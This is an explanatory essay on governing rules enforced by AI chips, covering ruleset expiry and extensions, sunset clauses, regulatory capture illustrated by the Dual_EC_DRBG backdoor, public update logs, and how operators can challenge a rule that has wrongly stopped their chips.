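An operator can put off a new rule only until its current licence or ruleset expires, so the delay varies from chip to chip. If permissions last 90 days, a chip that renewed the day before a new rule appeared could ignore it for 89 days, while one due for renewal the next day would have to adopt it almost at once. If renewals are evenly spread:

average delay = length of permission ÷ 2

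If chips renew their 90-day permissions on evenly spread dates, a rule change takes an average of 45 days to reach a chip, and a third of the chips will have switched after 30 days. If every chip renewed on the same date, a change published the following day could take 89 days to reach any reluctant operator.

These delays apply mainly to stricter rules, because an operator who benefits from a change will install it as soon as the approvers have signed it and the operator knows about it. Expiry therefore does more to stop operators from keeping an old, lenient rule than to free them from an old, strict one.

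*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests starting with permissions that last about a month, so that approvers can quickly replace buggy firmware, and lengthening them as the firmware becomes more reliable. If AI began to advance faster, the approvers could shorten them again. Petrie and Aarne note that if a chip measures time by counting clock cycles, an operator could secretly leave it idle to save up permitted use. A 90-day allowance would last 180 days on a chip that ran half the time. They suggest requiring reports of use to reduce this risk.

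An expiring rule must be signed again to stay in force, but officials can sign without examining it. If seven governments renewed a ruleset four times a year, they would produce up to 28 signatures a year, none of which would prove that an official had looked at new evidence. To show this, each renewal would need a short public statement of how far the proxy had drifted from what it was meant to measure, whether the rule's purpose still applied, and which law was in force.

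### How a rule can survive when most approvers reject it

If chips stop when their ruleset expires, a disagreement about the next one could shut down computers worldwide. The basic design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore requires all approvers to sign a new rule but allows a smaller group, such as a majority, to extend the current one. This prevents a single government from stopping every chip, but it can also keep a rule in force that almost nobody supports.

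Suppose seven governments, A to G, must all sign a change, and any four can extend the current ruleset for 90 days. Six of them want to remove an outdated compute cap, but A wants to keep it because it holds back a rival's companies:

1. B to G sign a new ruleset without the cap. A refuses, so the chips reject it.
2. The current ruleset approaches its expiry date. Without an extension, all the chips will stop.
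3. B to G dislike the cap, but they dislike a worldwide shutdown more. Four of them sign the extension.
4. Ninety days later, they face the same choice.

After two years, the chips will have accepted eight extensions of a cap that six of the seven governments reject. An outsider who looked only at the signatures might conclude that most of the governments supported it.

The six could refuse to extend the ruleset and hope A gives in first. This might work if A depended on the chips more than they did. It would be reckless if A had secretly found a way to run its own chips without permission, because the shutdown would then affect only the six.

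The result depends on both thresholds:

| Signatures to change a rule | Signatures to extend it | Refusals that block a change | Refusals that stop an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With the thresholds in the top row, A could extend the rule indefinitely on its own. If all seven governments had to sign an extension, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing. Letting five governments change the rules would solve the problem in the example, but those five could also impose an abusive rule on the other two.

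With a good baseline, the six could let an outdated rule lapse without stopping every hospital and business. The paper suggests that a generous enough baseline might make extensions unnecessary. But the six would still lose large training runs, so they might keep extending the cap if those runs mattered more to them than removing it.

Governments that sign an extension could at least make their disagreement visible by publishing whether they would keep, amend or repeal each rule in the set. If most wanted to repeal a rule but kept signing extensions, outsiders would know that the rule was still in force because of the procedure. Designers could also limit a ruleset to, say, four extensions by ordinary majority and require six signatures for any more. That would force the governments to confront the dispute, but it would risk the shutdown that extensions were meant to prevent. Secret extensions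 are a different problem, because outsiders wouldn't know what the chips had accepted.

### Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and measured triggers

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Once the law lapses, the people it restricted are usually free to act. The expiry of a chip's ruleset can have the opposite effect, because the chip stops working or falls back to its baseline. The chip equivalent of a sunset clause would remove one rule and leave the rest of the firmware running.

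There are other ways to make rule-makers look again:

| Method | What starts the process | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date | The rule ends | Legislators may renew it without much thought, or let a useful rule lapse |
| Scheduled review | A date | The rule continues | Officials can complete the review without changing anything |
| Measured trigger | A result, such as a small model passing a danger test | Depends on the law | It responds only to changes that somebody thought to measure |

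Sunset clauses have a mixed record, and they achieve little when the government can continue the same rule under a different power. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the export controls on computers in the 1990s, had an expiry date. It lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, but presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and relying on another law. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018.

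Surveillance law provides a slightly more encouraging example. Congress set 16 provisions of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline led to hearings and some new safeguards, and Congress then made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. Legislators may have concluded that the powers were useful, but the outcome suggests that an expiry date is more likely to start a debate about a rule than to end the rule.

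LawAI reports that US agencies often treat scheduled reviews as a formality, although such reviews often work well in other countries. The computer controls show that a review can be inadequate even when Congress specifies what it must contain. Under a 1997 law, the President had to assess foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security whenever he changed the threshold. GAO found the analysis inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006, but the new thresholds took effect anyway. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the executive branch to comply with existing law.

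A review is more likely to be genuine if a bad one has consequences. For a chip rule, approvers could refuse to sign an extension until an independent auditor had confirmed that the review contained the required evidence. The auditor would judge only whether the rule-maker had done the analysis, not whether the cap should be higher or lower. Such an audit would have caught the claim about the ten server companies, which GAO disproved by doing little more than contacting them.

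The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without a new Act, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, has three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If efficiency tripled every year, a six-month wait would leave the threshold out of date by a further factor of about 1.7.

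The Commission has to decide when the EU's threshold needs to change, because nothing triggers an update automatically. In the meantime, the Act lets officials correct individual errors. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. A threshold enforced by a chip would not allow these corrections unless somebody could sign exceptions.

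A measured trigger would remove some of the discretion over when to begin. For a compute cap, the law could require a review within 30 days if any of these happened:

- A model trained with less than half the capped computation passed a named test of dangerous abilities.
- The number of developers above the cap doubled, and none of their new models passed that test.
- A court or legislature withdrew the legal basis of the rule.
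- More than 1% of registered chips attested to an old version or failed to answer.

These figures are examples that a rule-maker would have to adjust. The triggers should use test results and records instead of forecasts, since industry's forecast of the server market proved badly wrong in 2002. They also need an independent tester, because a developer that benefits from a high cap has little reason to report that small models have become dangerous.

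Letting a trigger change the cap by itself would be unwise, because a chip can't check whether a safety test was fair, so whoever signed the result would effectively become the rule-maker. A trigger that only starts a review leaves the decision with people who can question the evidence. The law must still specify what happens if they miss the deadline. A location check or a reporting duty should lapse, since a short gap would do limited harm. If the rule caps training that could lead to a catastrophe, governments might reasonably keep it in force during the delay, but they should then have to publish the overdue evidence and explain why they had not decided.

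## How can a captured rule be detected?

A rule is captured when its content, signing or continuation serves a particular interest against the rule's stated purpose. The people responsible usually have a reason to hide this, whereas a rule can become stale without anyone wanting it to. Some rules are both stale and captured. For example, a government might veto the repeal of an outdated compute cap because the cap holds back a rival's companies. Everyone could see the veto, but the government's motive would not be visible.

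### What counts as evidence of capture?

Economists usually trace the theory of capture to a 1971 article by George Stigler. He claimed that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and operated mainly for its benefit, though he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler also proposed testing a regulation by finding out who gains and who loses from it, then inferring its real purpose from those effects.

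Almost any rule would look captured under this test. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. A compute cap, for example, helps companies whose models are too small to reach it, whatever the legislature had in mind. Carpenter and Moss ask for three kinds of evidence instead:

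1. An account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and towards a special interest.
3. Action by the special interest that it intended to cause the shift, and that plausibly did cause a good part of it.

A chip rule's stated purpose is the most convenient account of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter similarly suggests comparing what American agencies do with the statutes that Congress passed. This works badly if the special interest also helped to write the statute.

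Carpenter and Moss focus on industries but accept that other groups can capture regulation too. With AI chips, that group might well be a government. They call it "corrosive capture" when an interest weakens a rule, as when a developer persuades officials to leave a loophole in a compute cap. Such a loophole might attract less attention than a new restriction, because no operator would complain of a blocked chip.

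### Four points of entry

Someone who wants to capture a chip rule doesn't have to persuade the legislature. There are at least four places to apply pressure:

| Point of entry | Example | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's content | A company gets a compute cap set just above the size of its own largest model | Earlier drafts, lobbying records and the safety evidence for the number |
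| The technical standard | An agency supplies a constant that gives it secret access | How the designers chose each constant, and who proposed it |
| The approvers | A government sells its signature for a trade concession, or signs a second update in secret | Records of votes and signatures |
| The monitoring body | Inspectors overlook missing chips in one country | Repeat inspections by somebody else |

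A monitoring body can be captured gradually. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He predicted that the older the commission became, the more it would take the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss argue that this letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

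Repeat inspections would be better evidence. Suppose regular inspectors visit 100 data centres and report missing chips at two. A second team visits the same sites and finds missing chips at 14, of which 11 are in one country. The first team has clearly failed, but the cause might be bribery, poor training or a host government that kept it out of certain rooms. To show capture, an investigator would still need evidence of what that country's officials or companies did.

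A conflict of interest doesn't prove capture. Nvidia makes money from selling the chips whose locations it checks. That is a good reason for someone else to audit the results, but it doesn't show that Nvidia has ignored any missing chips.

### A rule can benefit one company without being captured

Suppose a government requires location checks on all exported chips, and only one manufacturer has suitable software ready. That manufacturer gains customers while its rivals catch up. If the rule is meant to detect smuggling and the government accepts any method that works, the manufacturer's advantage comes from having prepared better than the others.

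Now suppose the final rule requires a security circuit that only this manufacturer's chips contain. Independent engineers find that the circuit doesn't make the checks any more accurate, and earlier drafts of the rule didn't mention it. The manufacturer's emails show that its lobbyists asked for the requirement to exclude rivals. This would meet all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Without the emails, there would still be strong grounds to suspect capture, but officials might have added the requirement because they misunderstood the technology.

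A rule's long survival doesn't prove that it has been captured. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile companies stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, and concluded that they probably valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia, the difficulty of changing American law, or public support for the standard could also explain why it lasted. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that lazy, shortsighted or incompetent officials can produce rules that favour some interests over others.

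### The suspected back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

The best-documented warning for chip rules comes from a standard for generating random numbers. Computers use unpredictable numbers to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read the messages those keys protect. In June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published a standard with four approved generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency.

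Dual EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, which anyone could read in the standard. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret internal state and repeats three steps:

1. It uses its state to calculate a temporary secret number, r.
2. It multiplies Q by r and releases most of one coordinate of the result as its random output.
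3. It multiplies P by r and uses one coordinate of the result as its next state.

The weakness is a possible hidden relationship between the two points. Suppose somebody knows a number e for which P = e × Q. From the output, they can reconstruct r × Q and then calculate:

e × (r × Q) = r × (e × Q) = r × P

From this they can compute the generator's next state and every later output without learning r. If e is 3 and r is 7, for example, they see 7Q and multiply it by 3 to get 21Q, which equals 7P because P equals 3Q.

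The generator holds back 16 bits of each coordinate, so an attacker must try 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, presented in August 2007 by the Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson, reported experiments with a Q they had chosen themselves. In their experiments, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state every time.

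Whoever chose Q could have computed it by multiplying P by a secret number, and anyone who knows that number can easily calculate e. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They didn't know how the designers had chosen Q, so they couldn't tell whether anyone held the secret number.

Insiders had been asking the same question for years. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct the history from emails, drafts and public documents:

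| Date | Event | When the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | John Kelsey of NIST asks where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replies that the NSA rejected a safer way to generate it and barred him from discussing the idea publicly | 2014 |
| By January 2005 | Two cryptographers at the company Certicom discover the attack | Years later |
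| March and May 2006 | Academic papers show that Dual EC's output is biased | At once |
| August 2007 | Shumow and Ferguson describe the possible back door | At once |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report on classified NSA memos that appear to confirm it | At once |

In November 2007, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's article *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* publicised the weakness in Dual EC and advised people never to use it. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, so it was not withdrawing the generator.

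Bernstein and colleagues report that dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC and that the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products. Most academic cryptographers had assumed that Dual EC was abandoned. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. The United States had also persuaded the International Organization for Standardization to replace its own draft, which 19 of 24 voting countries had approved, with a text that included Dual EC.

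The leaks of September 2013 had a much faster effect. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. RSA warned its developers on 19 September, according to an update to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). In April 2014 NIST removed the generator from its draft, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) reproduces NIST's statement. NIST also began a review of how it develops cryptographic standards. It issued the final revision of the standard in June 2015.

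In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used the random number generator Dual EC with a different value for the constant Q, and Juniper had said that a second generator processed the output and made it safe. Outside researchers found that a programming error made the firewalls skip the second generator, and that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Whoever chose the replacement could probably decrypt private traffic through the firewalls. A government that trusts the designer of a back door therefore still has to worry that someone else will take it over.

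### What openness revealed, and how long action took

Because NIST had published the algorithm, outsiders could look for the weakness without permission, and they found it about 14 months after the standard appeared. But they couldn't tell from the algorithm whether anyone had kept the secret number e, or what the designers intended. Evidence on those questions came from leaked memos, journalists and freedom-of-information requests. NIST advised against using Dual EC just over six years after the public warning, and issued a final standard without it after almost eight.

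By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the public already had the first two parts of the case in 2007. A random-number generator is meant to produce unpredictable numbers, and an unexplained constant that might make them predictable departs from that purpose. Later evidence strongly supports the third part, intent, although nobody has publicly produced the secret number.

NIST's reply to Schneier wrongly put the burden of proof on outsiders. They could hardly prove that the NSA held a secret number, whereas Dual EC's designers could have chosen the constant Q by a public method that ruled one out. The same problem arises with chips, as in China's dispute with Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites Dual EC as a precedent and recommends that rival countries review a design together, with a detailed justification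 for every choice. Reviewers could then reject a design because nobody can justify one of its constants, even without evidence that anybody meant harm.

### Does the chip run the published code?

People write and read programs as source code, which a tool called a compiler translates into the firmware that a chip runs. A rule-maker could publish the source code for a compute cap but sign firmware with an added exemption for one company.

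Reproducible builds can reveal whether signed firmware differs from its published source code. The developers publish the code with the exact compiler and settings they used, and remove anything that would vary between builds, such as timestamps. Independent engineers in several countries then compile the code themselves. If they all get firmware with the same fingerprint as the signed version, the signed version came from the published code. If even one bit differs, the fingerprints won't match and somebody has to explain why. Inspectors can then use attestation to check that chips are running firmware with that fingerprint.

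A matching fingerprint doesn't mean the code is fair. Engineers could have reproduced Dual EC perfectly, including its Q. A corrupt compiler could also insert the same hidden exemption for everybody who used it, so some engineers should use a compiler from an unrelated source to check the first one.

Hardware needs other checks, because a chip with a hidden circuit could attest to the correct firmware and still bypass it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Each device would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed. A back door in one would be of little use without a matching one in the other. In the paper's example, the extra parts raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. The blocs would still have to agree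 on an enclosure to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, and a false mismatch could stop an honest operator's work.

### An approver that secretly extends an old ruleset

Even if firmware works as intended, an approver can sign it in bad faith. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how an approver could publicly agree to a stricter ruleset while secretly keeping the looser one valid for its own use.

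Suppose three approvers, A, B and C, must all sign a new ruleset, but any one of them can extend the current one. On 1 March all three sign version 9, which lowers a compute cap from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Version 8 is due to expire on 31 March. A then does the following:

1. It reports that 5,000 chips have been lost in transit and moves them to a secret data centre. They still run version 8.
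2. It signs an extension of version 8 until 30 June and shows it to nobody.
3. It installs the extension on the 5,000 chips, which accept A's valid signature.
4. It trains models up to the old cap while everyone else obeys the new one.

The 5,000 chips cannot detect that version 9 exists, and rollback protection doesn't help because they never installed it. In June, A can sign another extension.

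The paper proposes the first three of these remedies. The public log is a further possibility:

| Remedy | Effect on A's plan | How A might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvers must sign an extension | A needs help from B or C | A makes a deal with B |
| Chips attest to their version | The 5,000 chips would report version 8 | A says that they are lost |
| A's signing device numbers each signature | A gap appears in the numbers that A publishes | A signs nothing else in public, or has a copy of the key |
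| Chips accept only extensions in a public log | Everyone can see the extension | Whoever runs the log helps to hide it |

Requiring two signatures would also let any two approvers block renewals to put pressure on the third.

A secret signature leaves a gap in the serial numbers, but the gap shows only when a later number appears. If the secret extension was number 58, nobody would notice until A published number 59. The approvers could shorten the wait by requiring each device to sign a dated public notice every week. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests that the device could refuse to sign two rulesets whose periods of validity conflict. This would prevent the extension instead of revealing it afterwards, as long as A's key had never existed outside the device.

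### How a public log of updates would work

An append-only log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly alter. Web browsers already rely on such logs. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Chrome has required new public certificates to appear in these logs since 2018.

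A log of chip updates could use the same mathematics. The operator calculates a fingerprint of each update and then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. With four updates, whose fingerprints are h₁ to h₄, the top fingerprint is:

top = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Here H is the fingerprint formula. If anyone altered or deleted an old update, the top fingerprint would change. To prove that the third update is in the log, the operator supplies only h₄ and the combined fingerprint of the first pair. A chip can calculate h₃ from the update, work out the top fingerprint, and check that the log's operator has signed it. For a log of about a million updates, the proof needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, and could travel with the update to a chip that has no internet connection.

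Designers would have to make chips demand this proof, because the checking routine that Petrie and Aarne publish has no such step.

The log's operator could still cheat by keeping two lists, a public one and one it shows only to A's secret data centre. The two lists would have different top fingerprints, but nobody would compare them if the data centre stayed hidden. A chip should therefore require proofs from several logs whose operators are unlikely to cooperate, such as one in each rival bloc. This would also let more operators block an update by refusing to list it.

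### Why it is harder to prove that nobody signed

If B accuses A of signing an extension and has a copy of it, B can publish the copy for anyone to check. A has no similar way to disprove a false accusation, because the public record would also be empty if A had signed and kept the signature secret.

Petrie and Aarne write that proving an update was not signed would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. Suppose A keeps its key in three devices, in case of fire. Two produce complete records that don't include the extension, but the third is under repair and could have signed it. Even three clean records wouldn't be enough if somebody copied the key before loading it into the devices, so A would also have to show that the devices created the key themselves and never released it.

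If chips reject every update that isn't in a public log, a secret signature has no effect, so A no longer has to prove that it signed nothing else. The other approvers still have to trust the chips and the logs, but they can inspect those, whereas they could never search every place A might have hidden a copy of its key.

### What institutions should put on record

Technical records can show who signed an update but not why. Much of the evidence about Dual EC's origins would have been available a decade earlier if NIST had kept and published better records of its decisions.

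**Authorship and interests.** NIST's workshop documents named no designer for Dual EC, and the standard listed only two NIST employees as its authors. One of them, Kelsey, had written in a draft that the mathematics was at "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from NSA staff, among others. A reader who knew that an intelligence agency had supplied the generator and some of the advice would have had good reason to examine Q more closely. Everyone who drafts a section of a chip rule or proposes a number for it should disclose their name, employer and any financial stake. Approvers should also disclose anything they receive for signing.

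**Reasons and objections.** NIST's public collection of comments on the standard didn't include either of the 2006 papers on bias. The first arrived after the 1 February deadline, but NIST considered comments from others that arrived on 3 February and 31 March. A public list of every objection, with its date and NIST's answer, would have exposed this difference in treatment.

**Dissent.** Johnson knew of a safer way to choose Q but couldn't discuss it in public. A signed update doesn't record such disagreements, because a chip counts only approvals. Approvers should publish the votes and the minority's reasons separately from the update, and let technical staff file objections that their superiors can't remove.

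These records would not stop a determined liar, and officials could move sensitive conversations out of minuted meetings. But a false declaration is useful evidence if discovered, because it suggests somebody knew there was something to hide.

### Testing for unequal effects

Unequal effects are easier to measure than motives, but harder to interpret. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, which they called predation. Carpenter and Moss consider that label a vast inference from a statistical association, since useful safety rules could have the same effect.

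A better test compares cases that are alike in every way that matters to the rule's purpose. Suppose a chip authority refuses licences to 3% of domestic applicants and 15% of foreign ones. The gap might arise because the foreign applicants asked for larger clusters. If the authority still refuses foreign applicants five times as often when the clusters and planned work are the same, it needs a much stronger justification.

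The test is also useful when governments vote to slow down a chip type that one country mainly uses. Take country F again. Five of seven governments vote to halve the speed of its main model, X, which they say has a security flaw that lets operators evade a compute cap. The five own mostly another model, Y. All the chips are equally fast, and independent testers attack each model 100 times:

| Model | Chips in F | Chips in each of the five | Successful attacks |
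|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8,000 | 500 | 12 of 100 |
| Y | 500 | 7,000 | 11 of 100 |
| Z | 1,500 | 2,500 | 0 of 100 |

As before, F loses 40% of its computing power and each of the five loses 2.5%. The update does not slow Y, although Y is about as vulnerable as X. The result would be innocent if only X had the flaw. If the governments had applied their reason consistently and slowed both models, F would have lost 42.5% and each of the five 37.5%.

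This comparison establishes a shift away from the stated purpose and shows who gained from it, but it doesn't establish intent. The five might have tested X first and not yet have known about Y. An investigator could send them the results for Y and watch how they respond. If they promptly slow Y as well, or replace both restrictions with a repair, the original update was probably a mistake. If they leave Y alone for six months without a technical reason, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe, and messages about punishing F would then supply the missing evidence of intent.

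The investigator needs accurate figures on who owns which chips, and testers who don't work for any of the governments. The voters could also disguise the rule better. If X really were the only vulnerable model, they could slow it by half when a small repair would have been enough. The investigator would find nothing wrong by comparing models, and would also have to ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

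### Capture without a guilty party

Some influence leaves no message, payment or secret signature to find. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators who deal constantly with an industry begin to see problems as the industry does. Most engineers who understand AI chips well enough to write rules for them come from a few companies, and they might sincerely believe that only those companies' methods are secure. Carpenter and Moss would call the result capture only if the companies had deliberately shaped these beliefs for their own benefit and the public was worse off. They concede that this standard may miss real cases, but think false accusations are currently more common.

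Their standard is too demanding as a condition for repairing a rule, though it is reasonable for scholars and for anyone who wants to punish a company or accuse a government. Shumow and Ferguson suggested in 2007 that each copy of Dual EC use a new, random Q. Bernstein and colleagues note that NIST could also easily have generated a replacement Q itself. Either change would have removed the danger from the published Q, and NIST could have made it without deciding whether the NSA had done anything wrong.

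## How should a rule be challenged and revoked?

A mistaken rule on a chip is harder to correct than a published standard such as Dual EC, because the correction needs valid signatures and has to reach every chip. An operator whose chips have already stopped working because of the rule needs help much sooner than a correction can arrive.

### A hospital's chips stop

Suppose a hospital in Penang, Malaysia, is using its 64 AI chips to train a model to find tumours in scans. Seven governments control the ruleset, and any five can change it. One rule lets a chip run only while it holds a pass, a signed file that lasts 24 hours. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, issues a fresh pass every hour if the chip answers within 5 milliseconds. The hospital, the rule and the prices are imaginary.

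At 6 a.m. on Monday, a digger cuts a cable. The hospital's internet provider reroutes its traffic through Singapore, a journey of at least 900 km each way, so every reply takes at least 9 milliseconds. All 64 chips fail the check, but their last passes are valid until Tuesday morning.

Petrie's unlicensed chip returns an error message, which the hospital would see only after its chips had stopped. A better design would send an alert on Monday to the hospital and to the licensing office that runs the landmark server. The alert would state the rule, the measured delay, the limit and when the passes run out. This might give a smuggler a day's warning, but a smuggler whose chips kept failing would soon find out anyway. The hospital would have to tell the university that shares its cluster, since the licensing office has no record of who else depends on the cluster.

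At 6 a.m. on Tuesday, the chips save their work and stop. The hospital starts to collect evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The internet provider's fault report | Why the replies are slow | It doesn't show where the chips are |
| A signed attestation from each chip | Which chips they are and what firmware they run | It doesn't show where they are either |
| The same failure at a nearby government office | The fault affects sites whose location nobody doubts | A smuggler could take advantage of a real fault |
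| A fast reply to a portable landmark server at the hospital | The chips' signing keys are nearby | Somebody may have extracted the keys |
| An inspector's visit | The chips are in the building | It takes days to arrange |

Records from before the fault would help too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that logs could stay on site, like an aircraft's black box, unless somebody needs them after an incident. If location checks had their own log, the hospital could hand it over without revealing anything about its patients or its model.

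On Thursday, an adjudicator decides whether the chips may run while the inquiry continues. Lawyers call this interim relief. The adjudicator shouldn't work for the licensing office, which would be judging its own equipment. She could borrow the four questions that US courts ask before they suspend an official decision during an appeal:

- Is the challenger likely to win?
- Would it otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair?
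- Would a suspension hurt anybody else?
- What does the public interest favour?

The hospital has good answers to the first and third questions, because the fault report explains the delay and 64 chips can do little damage in two weeks. The second is harder, since money can make up for most of the lost research time. The adjudicator orders the licensing office to issue 14-day passes, and the chips restart at 6 a.m. on Friday. The following Tuesday, an inspector brings a portable landmark server. The chips respond in 0.2 milliseconds, which puts their keys within 20 km of the server, and the serial numbers match the register, so the hospital wins its challenge.

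The hospital's chips were idle for 72 hours, which cost it $13,824 at $3 per chip per hour. The internet provider caused the slow connection, but the chips shut down because of the rule. The rule-maker should pay, perhaps from licence fees, because its choice of a 5-millisecond limit determined how many honest owners would fail. If operators bore the cost, the rule-maker would have little reason to relax a limit that was too tight. But an operator who had ignored Monday's warning should bear part of the loss.

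### Should a chip stop or continue when a check fails?

A rule fails closed if the chip stops when a check fails, and fails open if the chip continues. The better choice depends on how many failures are false alarms and on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose 10,000 sites have clusters like the hospital's, and smugglers have moved ten of them abroad. In one month, nine of the ten fail the check. So do 1% of the others, about 100 sites, because of network faults. Only 8% of the failures therefore involve smuggling. An idle cluster costs its owner $4,608 a day, and suppose a smuggled one does $20,000 of harm a day:

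| Policy | Cost at each of 9 smuggled sites | Cost at each of 100 honest sites | Average daily cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | None | $4,608 a day | About $4,200 |
| Fail open | $20,000 a day | None | About $1,700 |

Failing open is cheaper here, even though each smuggled cluster does more than four times as much harm as an idle one. Failing closed becomes cheaper once a smuggled cluster does more than about $51,000 of harm a day. Breaking a location rule for 64 chips probably wouldn't cause that much harm. Breaking a rule against catastrophic training runs easily could, though nobody can estimate the harm with much confidence.

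People would also adapt to whichever policy the rule-maker chose. If chips always continued after a failed check, a smuggler could block the check. If they always stopped, anyone who could cut a cable or overload a landmark server could shut down the chips in every hospital in the region.

A grace period would deal with both problems if it lasted about as long as an ordinary fault. If honest faults last three days, three days of grace would save the 100 honest owners about $1.4 million, while the nine smugglers would do $540,000 of harm. A longer period would help only the smugglers. Chips would also have to limit how often an operator could use the grace period, or a smuggler could fail the check every week. If all the chips that use one landmark server failed the check in the same minute, the server would probably be the cause, and the licensing office could extend every pass at once.

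Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare, and they guess that operators would normally consider an extra cost of 1 to 2% significant. Three idle days are 0.8% of a cluster's year, so a single fault like the hospital's would use up much of the extra cost that operators are likely to accept.

### An exception for one operator

The adjudicator gave the hospital an exception, which is the easiest remedy to carry out. The licensing office confirms each chip's identity by attestation and signs a longer pass that names the chip. The hospital loads the pass, and the chip checks the signature and restarts. No government has to sign anything, and rollback protection doesn't matter because the firmware stays the same.

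An exception works only if the engineers planned for it. The firmware must accept passes that last longer than the usual 24 hours, and a locked chip must keep enough circuits running to check a signature. An exception can't restore a chip whose tamper response has already erased its keys.

Some operators keep their machines offline for security. Staff could carry the pass to these machines on a memory stick, or send it through a data diode, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for frequent licence renewals. But an offline chip can't reply to a landmark server, so a rule based on reply times would lock every offline chip. The rule-maker would need to offer the owners of these chips inspections instead.

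### Suspension and repeal

If the same rule locked 300 honest sites in a month, the governments would do better to change it than to sign thousands of exceptions. They could suspend the rule for a fixed time or repeal it.

If version 12 introduced the rule, rollback protection would stop operators from going back to version 11. Engineers would have to remove the rule from the current code, test the result and issue it as version 13 with five new signatures. For a suspension, version 13 would also need an end date and a secure clock to bring the rule back. It would be quicker if the original firmware had a setting that five governments could use to turn the rule off. Rollback protection becomes useful after a repeal, because once the counter reaches 13, nobody can restore the old rule by reinstalling version 12.

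A legislature can repeal the law behind a rule without changing anything on the chips. Suppose 10,000 chips apply a rule when its repeal takes effect:

| Day | Event | Chips that still apply the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The repeal takes effect | 10,000 |
| 14 | Engineers finish testing version 13 | 10,000 |
| 30 | The fifth government signs it | 10,000 |
| 37 | Most operators have installed it | 1,000 |
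| 120 | Only offline, stored and lost chips remain | 200 |

For the first 30 days, every chip enforces a rule that has no legal basis. The hospital could win in court on day 1 and still have no working chips. The legislature would do better to repeal the rule at once and require the licensing office to grant exceptions on request until the update arrives. Postponing the repeal until the update is ready would keep a bad rule lawful for longer.

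Lost chips matter less for a repeal than for a new restriction, because a repealed restriction that remains on a lost chip affects only whoever has it. If the missing chips run a more lenient ruleset, other governments will worry about how they are being used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that authorities could rebuild confidence by verifiably refusing operating licences to missing chips. An owner who later found the chips would need a way to prove ownership and have the refusal lifted.

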